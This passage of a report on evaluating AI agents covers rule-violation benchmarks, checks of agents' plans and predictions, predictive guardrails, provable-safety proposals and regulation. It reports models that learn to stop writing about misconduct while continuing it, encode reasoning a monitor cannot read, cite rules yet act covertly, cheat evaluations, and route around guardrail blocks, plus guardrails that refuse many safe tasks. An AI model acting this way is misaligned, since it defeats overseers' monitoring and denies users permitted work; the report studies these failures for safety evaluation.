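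BABA-Bench relies less on a model's judgement, because ordinary software decides whether each action had the necessary permission and evidence. But a language model first translates the agent's requests into operations that the software can check, and the researchers did not measure how accurate these translations were in the evaluated runs.

Some violations are trivial. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect outcome score. Of the 723 violations AgentPex recorded for this model, 449 broke a rule against writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. The model broke this rule in 128 of its 140 runs, so this rule alone could account for most of those 48 runs. In another violation, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 but didn't use the required calculator.

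The same tool also found seven instances in which o4-mini skipped a required identity check before changing a customer's account. Skipping that check is far more serious than combining a message with a tool call, but the two weigh equally in a count of runs with any violation. Cao and colleagues' exclusion rule has the same drawback. A company that uses such counts should grade violations by the harm they could do, or its staff may start ignoring the warnings.

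Faults in a benchmark can produce false successes as well as false violations. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that did not account for legitimate ways to help the customer. In other runs, the simulated customer approved an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry it out. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident. Reading the action record can reveal such faults. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from safety tests and reports problems such as refusals and faulty tools, either of which could look like a lack of ability if only the outcome were scored.

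BABA-Bench provides the strongest evidence of the three studies, because its rules come from expert advocates and no language model does the grading. The violations it records are also rarely trivial. The largest group of permission failures, 584 of 1,365 across all runs, involved exchanging a patient's information without consent. But its 47 cases come from a single platform, so 28 percent is not an estimate of how often agents in general break rules while reaching a correct outcome.

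### What the action record leaves out

All three studies check what agents did and said against a set of rules. They are good evidence that an evaluator should read the action record as well as the outcome. None of them tests whether the evaluator would learn anything more from the agent's predictions or plans.

AgentPex generates its own "predicted plan" from the customer's request and compares it with the actions the agent took. The comparison does not use the agent's own intentions.

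In a BABA-Bench experiment, Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified safe route through each case. The share of runs with correct outcomes and no violations rose from 30 to 92 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44 to 97 percent for Muse Spark 1.2. These models could usually follow a safe plan but often failed to find one, which is a reason to examine their plans. The experiment doesn't show that someone who read those plans could have predicted which runs would go wrong.

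Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour. Suppose the company requires the agent to check the last 14 days of access logs before it deletes a folder. The agent checks them, finds no access to old_exports, writes that no program uses the folder, and deletes it. The billing program then switches to a backup. The outcome is good and the agent has broken no rule, but its prediction was wrong.

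The company could fix this by requiring 40 days of logs, and the action record would then show whether the agent had complied. But someone would first have to realize that 14 days is too short. Checking predictions could reveal dangers that nobody has written a rule for. There is little direct evidence for this, although in CivWorldBench, the strategy-game benchmark, some good final forecasts came with poor intermediate ones.

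### What a plan check could add

The value of a plan check depends on how much its result should change an evaluator's mind about a run that has already passed. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's passing runs depend on a dangerous misprediction, such as the belief that nothing uses old_exports. Suppose also that a check of the agent's stated plans and predictions flags 60 percent of these runs and 10 percent of the other passing runs.

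Out of 1,000 passing runs, 50 are dangerous, and the check flags 30 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 other runs. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged run is dangerous:

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{30}{125} = 24\%$$

For the runs that the check doesn't flag, the chance is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.4}{0.05 \times 0.4 + 0.95 \times 0.9} = \frac{20}{875} \approx 2.3\%$$

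An engineer who investigates flagged runs would find that about one in four is dangerous, compared with one in 20 runs picked at random. The company still couldn't treat the unflagged runs as safe, because they include 20 of the 50 dangerous ones.

These figures assume that the agent's stated plans are related to its behaviour. If they aren't, the check flags dangerous runs no more often than others, and the probability stays at 5 percent whatever the check's result. The table also covers a case in which the stated plan is informative in half the runs and irrelevant in the rest.

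| Stated plans | Dangerous runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Chance of danger after a flag | Chance of danger without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Informative** | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| **Informative half the time** | 35% | 10% | 16% | 3.7% |
| **Unrelated to behaviour** | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

A check can therefore be useful even if the agent's plans are only partly faithful. *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly argues that, for most practical purposes, written reasoning only needs to help an observer identify what the model does, such as whether it will cause harm.

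The share of runs that are dangerous matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 0.5 percent of passing runs are dangerous, a run flagged by the same check has a 2.9 percent chance of being dangerous, so an engineer would investigate about 34 flagged runs for each dangerous one.

A plan check also has to provide information that the action record doesn't. Suppose the company has already removed the runs in which the agent failed to check the logs, and 2 percent of the remaining runs are dangerous. If the plan check works as well on these runs as before, a flag raises the probability that a run is dangerous to 11 percent. But if the check mainly flags agents that never mention checking the logs, the company will already have removed most of the dangerous runs the check can detect, so the check will add much less.

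To find out whether the 60 percent is realistic, the company needs runs in which it knows the prediction was dangerous. It can get these by copying servers, then removing the copies' backups and setting their clocks past the end of the month. If the check flags 30 of 50 such runs, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate is still about 46 to 72 percent. The company also needs runs with correct predictions to measure false alarms.

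### When plan scores become training targets

Rewarding an agent for passing a working plan check can do some good, but it may also teach the agent to hide misconduct. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which adding a monitor of written reasoning to the reward could improve a model's performance and reduce some unwanted behaviour. The same experiments showed that a model can learn to stop writing about misconduct while continuing it. Emmons and colleagues found that such training can also produce encoded reasoning, whose real meaning a monitor can't read.

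On the server, a check might flag any plan that deletes a folder without mentioning a backup. The agent could earn the reward by looking for a backup, or by writing that one exists without looking. If the check covers only the plan, training rewards both equally, and writing the sentence takes less work.

The Roadmap suggests that how a model hides its reasoning depends on what the monitor penalizes. If the monitor penalizes particular topics, the model may use other words for them. If it penalizes anything suspicious or hard to understand, the model may learn to hide its reasoning in text that looks innocent.

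Suppose training on the plan check leaves the number of dangerous runs at 50 in 1,000, but the check now flags only 15 percent of them and 5 percent of the others. Total flags fall from 125 to 55, even though just as many runs are dangerous. A flagged run now has a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, down from 24 percent, and an unflagged run has a 4.5 percent chance, close to the 5 percent rate among all runs. Flags could also fall because the agent has learned to predict better. To tell the difference, the company would have to rerun the tests on servers without backups and look at the outcomes.

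OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against covert actions shows that a model can learn to discuss rules without always following them. The Decoder reports that the models sometimes cited the rules correctly but still acted covertly, and in other cases misquoted the rules to justify what they did. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' first attempts to train a model to write forecasts similarly produced forecasts that were convincing but often wrong.

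A developer can reduce the risk by rewarding predictions that come true instead of plans that look safe, because rewording a prediction about the billing program doesn't change whether the program runs. The agent could still avoid difficult predictions, so the developer would have to choose the questions. Rewarding only outcomes puts no direct pressure on what the agent writes, but it can teach the agent to exploit weaknesses in how the developer checks the result.

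A check that works today may stop working even without deliberate training on plans. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When the company repeats its measurements for a new model, it should use test cases that were not used in training. If the agent still makes dangerous predictions in those cases and the check flags fewer of them, the company should stop treating an unflagged plan as a reason for confidence.

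## Checking a plan's consequences before it is carried out

A company that doubts its agent's predictions can add a predictive guardrail, a second system that makes its own forecast of each proposed action's consequences and checks that forecast against a rule. The guardrail then allows the action, blocks it or returns it to the agent for revision. This is the most direct safety use of a world model, because a correct forecast can prevent damage that an outcome score would only record afterward.

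### From a draft report to a decision

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with an agent that may publish summary statistics but no personal identifiers. Such an agent might write a report on late payments and propose to publish it with customers' names and account numbers still in the appendix.

The guardrail receives the draft, the proposed action, the recent history and the rule. It predicts that anyone who opens the report will be able to read the names, finds that this breaks the rule, and blocks publication and explains why. The agent deletes the names and proposes the new version. The guardrail has to assess this version from scratch, because the account numbers may still be there. If the agent uses up its permitted attempts, the task ends without a published report.

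Each step can go wrong. The guardrail may overlook the appendix. If the rule bans "personal data" without saying whether account numbers count, a correct forecast can still lead to the wrong decision. If the guardrail blocks the plan, the agent may move the appendix to a separate file and publish that.

The guardrail also needs a threshold for blocking. If p is the probability that publication causes a leak, L the cost of a leak and c the cost of blocking, then blocking is worthwhile when

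$$p\,L > c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a leak is 200 times as bad as a delay, the guardrail should block a plan whenever the probability of a leak exceeds 0.5 percent. This rule requires calibrated probabilities, but a language model's risk score of 0.3 may not correspond to a 30 percent chance of a leak.

### SafePred

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate desktop computers. The paper describes an agent that upgrades a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The upgrade works for that project but breaks other programs that depend on the old version. A guardrail that checks only whether the command looks safe now would probably allow it.

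For each proposed action, SafePred's language model predicts what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including any irreversible effects. It then lists the rules the action would break. If the risk is too high, it sends the agent advice, and the agent revises both the action and its overall plan.

In the main tests, the agent used GPT-4o and the guardrail used Qwen3-Max. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks, and WASP contains website tasks in which attackers have planted malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, which also used Qwen3-Max, checks the agent's output against rules but does not forecast consequences.

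| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed rules | OS-Harm: completed task | WASP: followed rules | WASP: completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| **HarmonyGuard** | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| **SafePred** | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

SafePred improved safety and task completion, but the evidence that it prevents delayed harm, its main purpose, is weaker. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, it also followed the rules in all 44 but completed only one task.

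The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35 percent, but that appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks. The paper's other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred and 10 without a guardrail.

SafePred's better recognition of risk probably explains only part of its lead over HarmonyGuard. When both judged the same recorded steps from WASP, SafePred was right 90.6 percent of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5 percent. SafePred's advice and revised plans may therefore have contributed more to its 21-point lead in completed WASP tasks. Compared with using no guardrail, SafePred nearly doubled token use on OS-Harm and tripled the running time.

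### Later guardrails

Several groups published predictive guardrails later in 2026. One of these guardrails, *SafeMCP* (2026), also removes tools that would let the agent reach an unsafe state, so the agent can't choose them.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to summarize how the rest of a task is likely to unfold, then use the summary to judge whether the agent should continue. Across four benchmarks, attacks and other unsafe behaviour succeeded 7 percent of the time on average with this guardrail, compared with 40 percent without one and 23 percent with six alternative guardrails. On one benchmark, the agent completed 68 percent of harmless tasks, the same as without a guardrail.

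Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the forecast mattered. Removing it raised the average attack success rate on three benchmarks from 7.2 to 12.3 percent, though this could be partly because they had trained the model to expect a forecast. Replacing the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next lowered the rate to 5.2 percent, which is better evidence that the content mattered. However, training the forecasts only to resemble what actually happened next doubled the attack success rate. The model did best when training also rewarded forecasts that led to correct safety judgements.

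Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, built a guardrail for agents that operate phones. It screens the user's request, then describes in words what each proposed tap would do. The researchers summarized its performance on 250 tasks with a risk-cost score, where lower is better:

$$0.8 \times \text{share of risky tasks completed} + 0.2 \times \text{share of safe tasks refused}$$

The guardrail reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.15 for GPT-5.1, from 0.37 to 0.18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.35 to 0.14 for a smaller Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also report the scores with other weights, so the underlying rates can be calculated. GPT-5.1 completed about 37 percent of risky tasks without the guardrail and 13 percent with it. But with the guardrail it also refused about 22 percent of safe tasks, up from about 1 percent, and completed 65 percent of them, down from 92 percent. People who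 use a phone agent mainly for safe tasks might therefore turn the guardrail off.

SeerGuard's world model correctly answered 76 percent of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83 percent for people. A related model, trained only to predict screens, was slightly better at these questions than the original Qwen model but worse at detecting risky tasks. Yu and colleagues conclude that a guardrail also needs training on what counts as dangerous.

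Speed matters too, because a guardrail may have to check every action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next state as a compact set of numbers instead of text, which takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On one benchmark, the prediction mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, DreamGuard wrongly flagged 25 percent of safe runs instead of 10 percent, while the share of unsafe runs it caught hardly changed (76 instead of 77 percent).

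Lin and colleagues set the threshold by recording the highest risk score in each of a set of safe runs and choosing a value that only a small share of those runs exceeded. On new runs from the same benchmark, DreamGuard caught 96 percent of unsafe runs and gave false alarms on 4 percent of safe ones. Judging by the percentages, this test seems to have included only 27 runs of each kind. On three other benchmarks, with the same threshold, DreamGuard caught 74 to 77 percent of unsafe runs and gave false alarms on 10 to 29 percent of safe ones. A company using such a guardrail should reset the threshold using safe runs from its own servers.

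Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, which caught only 15 to 38 percent of unsafe runs across the four benchmarks. They had built a competing system, and most of this test used recorded runs, in which SafePred's advice could not influence the agent. Still, the results give reason to doubt that SafePred's near-perfect scores would hold in other settings.

Accurate judgements about single actions may also make little difference to how tasks end. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails that judge each action without a separate forecast. The best one classified 80 percent of actions correctly. An agent then attempted 45 desktop tasks where a tempting shortcut would cause damage, such as deleting a user's whole browsing history when asked to clear only the YouTube entries. It finished 17 tasks unsafely without the guardrail and 15 with it. On recorded actions from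 tasks of this kind, the guardrail was right only half the time.

### Forecasts that agents can't ignore

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the forecasts themselves make agents safer. They used four models to control agents in two environments, and the model that controlled the agent usually made the forecasts too. In HarnessAudit, agents handle digital work such as filing compliance reports, with limits on which tools and records they may use and what information they may share. In IS-Bench, agents do simulated household tasks that involve hazards.

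Each agent worked under three conditions: without outside forecasts, with advisory forecasts that it could request and was free to ignore, and with binding forecasts, where the guardrail had to approve an action before the agent could take it. The table gives the results for digital work. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and allow partial credit.

| Acting model | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
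|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts improved safety for all four models, but GLM and GPT-5.6 Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Gemini's safety gain of 2.7 points could be mostly chance, because Qwen's safety score without forecasts varied by 2 points across three comparisons (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8) with no change to the agent.

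Binding forecasts were less useful in the household tasks. The share of runs that achieved the goal and passed the safety checks rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini but fell for the other three models. GLM's share fell from 28 to 21 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra's share hardly changed, but the proportion of its actions that failed rose from 6 to 13 percent.

The binding checks also increased average token use 6.3-fold in the digital tasks, from about 135,000 to 850,000 per task, and about threefold in the household tasks. Each check repeats much of the task's history, and each blocked proposal leads to a new one that needs its own check.

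Advisory forecasts had little effect on safety. Like agents that ignore an optional simulator, these agents requested forecasts in only 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and at most 16 percent of household tasks. In digital tasks, they usually changed their next action after receiving a forecast, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20 percent.

### Risks further ahead

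Zhao and colleagues tested seven models' forecasts separately on recorded runs. Each model read the history up to a proposed action, then predicted whether that action and each later one would break a rule. It predicted as many as six actions ahead in digital work and three in household tasks.

Several models detected far fewer of the risky actions beyond the first, even when their overall accuracy stayed about the same. When most actions are safe, a model can miss many risks and still have high accuracy. If 10 of 100 actions are risky and a model flags only 3 of them, with no false alarms, it is 93 percent accurate but misses 70 percent of the risks. The company should therefore ask what share of risky actions a guardrail catches.

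The decline was uneven, and it combines two kinds of error, because a model predicting whether the fourth action will break a rule has to guess both what the agent will do next and what would follow from it. The server example is different because once the agent has deleted old_exports, the billing program will fail at the end of the month almost regardless of the agent's next few commands. The study doesn't test how well models predict such delayed effects.

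### What happens when the forecast is wrong on purpose

A guardrail can improve safety even if the agent doesn't use the forecast's content. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the forecasts in the digital tasks. In one condition, they replaced the guardrail's explanation with irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, but its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

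This result shows that Qwen did not need the explanation to be safer, not that the forecast was useless. The guardrail still used the original forecast to decide whether to block each action, and a block stops an action whether or not the agent understands the reason. The explanation seemed to help Qwen find another way to finish its work. GLM showed a similar pattern, but Gemini became less safe and completed less work when it received irrelevant text.

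In another condition, the researchers reversed the forecasts, so that the guardrail tended to block actions it had classified as safe and allow those it had classified as risky. They also replaced the forecasts with real results by carrying out each proposed action in a copy of the environment. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score.

| Guardrail's information | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
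|---|---|---|---|
| **No guardrail** | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| **Ordinary forecast** | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| **Reversed forecast** | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| **Result from a copy** | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents scored highest on safety when the forecasts were reversed, probably because they got so little done. For example, an agent that is blocked from publishing can't expose private identifiers. A rise in the safety score is therefore weak evidence of good forecasting. A useful comparison would be a guardrail that blocks the same share of actions at random. If the random guardrail scores as well on both safety and completion, the forecasts provide no added benefit.

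Gemini scored 10 points higher on safety with the real results than with ordinary forecasts, and it completed no less work. The real results made no clear difference to safety for Qwen and GLM. Even accurate information doesn't ensure that a whole task goes well, because each test in the copy covered only one action and the agent could still break a rule later.

Zhao and colleagues' records include cases in which a correct warning did not prevent a safety failure. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guardrail scored the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action even though the strip was still live. The run failed its safety check.

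In other cases, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation that a plan was safe. One agent prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The guardrail found no violation, and the agent filed the report unchanged, but the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. An agent with no guardrail might have filed the same report, but people at the company might trust a report more if it had passed a check.

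These experiments suggest that checking only outcomes or only the accuracy of predictions can mislead an evaluator. The reversed guardrail could be mistaken for the best one if judged only by whether runs ended without a violation. Real results did not make Qwen and GLM safer, although an evaluator who looked only at forecast accuracy would expect them to. To find out what a forecast contributes, an evaluator has to change it and see whether the agent's actions and the final outcome change too.

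### Replacing the forecast with a proof

A guardrail of this kind offers no guarantee, because a forecast of "no risk" may only mean that the model overlooked the danger. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much stricter check that combines a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines precisely which effects of the AI system are acceptable. The verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will not.

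For the server, the specification might be that every scheduled program can still read the files it needs at the end of the month. The world model would cover folders, permissions, programs and the effects of commands. Before the agent could delete old_exports, the verifier would have to prove that no scheduled program needs the folder. If it found no proof, the agent would have to free the space another way.

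The main objection is that a proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose the verifier proves that, in the model, the probability of breaking the specification within T steps is at most ε. Suppose also that at each step the model's probability for any event is within δ of the true one. The true probability of a violation can then be as high as

$$\varepsilon + T\delta$$

If ε is one in a million, T is 100 and δ is 0.001, this limit is about 10 percent. Almost all of it comes from possible errors in the model, so a stronger proof would barely lower it. Learned models are especially likely to miss rare events, which are often the ones that matter in safety work.

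Under the proposal, the world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it does not have to be complete. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution. A cautious model of the server could assume that any program with permission to read a folder might need it. The verifier would then not have to predict what the billing program does. The agent would be unable to delete many unused folders, but it could still compress the log files.

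This reply works only if someone knows which effects to include. If the billing program runs on another machine and reads old_exports over the network, a model that lists only local programs would omit the program. The proof would be valid for the model, but the invoices would still fail.

The definition also allows the verifier to use several world models. Suppose three models put the chance that billing fails at 1, 2 and 40 percent, and they are weighted 60, 35 and 5 percent based on the evidence. The weighted average is 3.3 percent, so a guardrail with a 5 percent threshold would allow the deletion, but one that applies the same threshold to the most pessimistic plausible model would block it. Using the most pessimistic model protects the company when its favoured model is wrong, provided that at least one of the others includes the danger.

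### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related approach called Scientist AI. It would generate theories that explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance is too high. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea.

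Removing goals is meant to make the forecasts more trustworthy. A guardrail with a goal could distort its forecasts to achieve it, for example by understating the risk of actions that serve that goal. Forecasts could still be wrong without this distortion. If the guardrail has no evidence that the billing program reads old_exports, it should at least report that it is uncertain, and the company could then check before allowing the deletion.

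### What ARIA is now funding

The largest public test of the guaranteed approach has changed direction. Dalrymple led the programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its plans included building a language and platform for writing formal world models and specifications and for checking proofs, and funding a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical work.

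In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had called off its selection of a machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple thought the programme would probably not have selected anyone. Frontier models were improving so quickly that they seemed likely to gain many of the required abilities without the programme's help.

Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is putting more effort into the tools for models and proofs. ARIA expects the first applications in cybersecurity and microelectronics. It is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware work correctly. The projects' targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

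This focus partly avoids the main objection, because engineers can describe a program or a chip much more exactly than a hospital or a power grid. For the company, a realistic goal might be a proof that the agent's commands can never alter certain folders. If someone had included old_exports among those folders, this would protect the invoices without anyone having to predict what the billing program will do.

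## What rules and standards ask for, and what they could ask for

The company can largely decide for itself whether to check its agent's predictions before a deletion. Official texts on evaluating AI models and agents rely mainly on outcomes and action records. Some also give evaluators access to written plans and reasoning, but neither the EU's code for advanced models nor Singapore's framework for agents requires anyone to compare an agent's predictions with what happened.

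### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission published a Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to explain how providers can meet these duties, including the duty to test their models (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025).

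The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties it covers applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk. Providers have to consider this list when they identify a model's risks. The concern is that better planning could let a model do more harm. Poor planning falls under a separate entry for lack of reliable performance. A provider could therefore assess how far ahead its model can plan without measuring how often its forecasts are wrong.

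Providers choose their own test methods. The Code lists question sets, benchmarks, task-based tests, adversarial testing and simulations as examples, and it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, and a provider can help show that they are by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Under this standard, a provider that tested an agent only on servers with backups should at least disclose that.

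The Code is more specific about access. Evaluation teams, including independent external ones, should have adequate access to the model, including its written reasoning and internal activity where appropriate. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A provider does not need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

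Providers also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples from every relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be the full record of a run. If an agent broke a rule in 10 percent of its runs, five random records would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.9^5). If it broke the rule in 1 percent of runs, the chance would be 5 percent. The AI Office can ask for more records, and 29 would give it a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation at the 10 percent rate.

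The Code's incident reports also cover near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Deleting old_exports on a server with an unexpected backup is similar, although the loss of one company's invoices would probably be too minor for the Code to cover. An evaluator who looks only at final outcomes can't recognise a near miss.

All these commitments apply to the model's provider. A company that builds its own agent on someone else's model and runs it on its own servers must find guidance elsewhere.

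### Guidance for companies that use agents

Singapore's government launched a framework for such companies on 22 January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May and updated it in June. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

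This framework covers plans in more detail than the EU Code does. It warns that an agent may form a plan that can't achieve the task, contradicts what the user wanted or drifts from an earlier plan. It recommends logging the agent's plan and reasoning so that the user can check them. It also recommends that organisations test the whole workflow before deployment, including reasoning and tool use, in realistic conditions and more than once.

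IMDA describes a case where logged reasoning was useful. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, and the agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its reasoning suggested that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. These mistakes call for different instructions, and the completed forms alone would not have shown which one had occurred. But the framework's advice on testing does not cover whether the logged reasoning determines what the agent does, or whether the predictions in it come true.

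In the United States, work on agents is at an earlier stage. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative does not itself impose duties on companies, but the law firm Pillsbury suggests it could lead to guidance that shapes government purchasing and the supervision of regulated industries.

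CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from December 2025, also gives practical advice on testing. It explains how CAISI uses language models to search agents' transcripts for cheating. The reviewing models were more reliable when CAISI gave them each task's intended solution. CAISI also encourages evaluators to share transcripts. After someone discovered that agents could exploit the stored code history in the SWE-bench bug-fixing tests, outsiders used published records to work out how this had affected the rankings.

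The company could apply the same advice to its servers by telling a reviewing model which programs use each folder. This would help the reviewer notice that the agent had deleted something the billing program needed, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had expected billing to fail.

*AI Agents in Action*, which the World Economic Forum published with the consulting firm Capgemini on 27 November 2025, has no legal force. It classifies agents by role, autonomy, predictability and context, and proposes safeguards to match. Predictability here means how easily people can foresee what an agent will do, not how well the agent foresees the effects of its actions. The paper also promotes continuous monitoring, which would mostly add to the record of agents' actions.

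The table compares the texts that go into most detail about evidence.

| | EU Code | Singapore framework | CAISI's testing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | Voluntary guidance | Advice to evaluators |
| **Final outcomes** | Task-based tests and benchmarks | Whether the agent completes tasks accurately | Whether cheating has inflated scores |
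| **Action record** | Random samples for the AI Office | Log each step, check rules and tool use | Review and share transcripts |
| **Plans and predictions** | Planning ability as a risk source, evaluator access to reasoning | Log plans and reasoning, include reasoning in tests | No separate advice |
| **Internal activity** | Evaluator access where appropriate | No advice in the testing section | No separate advice |

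### Whether a learned environment is valid

World models raise another problem for regulators when developers use them as learned simulators, which replace the real environment in training and testing. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), an issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), centres its policy proposal on this problem. It observes that AI rules have so far dealt mainly with the content a system generates and the actions it is authorised to take. It argues that regulators should also ask whether a learned environment is valid for its intended use, because an error in that environment can affect every system trained in it and every safety certificate that relies on it.

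A simulation's realistic appearance is poor evidence that it is valid. A system can also do well in simulation and then fail in the real world because of glare, worn parts or unexpected human behaviour. Zhang and colleagues list several newer benchmarks that test whether generated scenes obey physical laws or help robots plan, but conclude that none gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

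They recommend stricter rules the closer a system comes to safety-critical simulation or physical action. NIST would develop shared evaluation methods, and the agencies responsible for each industry would define the conditions a system has to handle. Until those methods mature, existing safety regimes would keep requiring thorough field tests. Both the evaluators and the people who choose the test conditions would be independent of the developer. Monitoring and incident reports would continue after deployment, because tests will always miss some rare conditions.

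The brief also proposes a time-stamped record of what a system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. On the server, this record would show that the agent had observed no recent changes to old_exports, inferred that nothing used the folder, and deleted it. An investigator could see that the agent was wrong about the present state. But the record contains no predicted effects, so it would not show if the agent had instead known that the billing program read the folder and wrongly expected the program to keep working without the files.

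The rest of the agenda goes beyond safety. Records that pair robots' actions with their results are scarce, and the brief proposes public datasets so that a few companies don't control this data. It also covers liability, jobs, military uses, and privacy in buildings full of sensors.

Fei-Fei Li, a co-author of the brief, is chief executive of World Labs, and the brief's classification of world models comes from her work there. HAI has also received money from Nvidia and Google, which both develop world models. According to the brief, its authors worked independently. Public investment and a lack of rigid rules would suit a company like World Labs, but independent testing and access to vendors' simulators would burden it. The argument about flawed simulators doesn't require trusting anyone, because a simple calculation shows how the failure occurs.

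### The car that learns to drive too fast in rain

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a world model that underestimates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in that model may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if the developer tests it in the same model.

Ignoring the time it takes to react, a car's stopping distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where v is its speed, μ measures the tyres' grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the car can see 50 metres ahead, and the real grip on a wet road is 0.4, but the world model behaves as if it were 0.7. In the model, the car can stop within 50 metres from any speed up to 94 kilometres per hour. If training rewards it for arriving quickly without crashing, it will learn to drive at about that speed. On a real wet road, stopping from 94 takes about 87 metres. The highest safe speed is 71.

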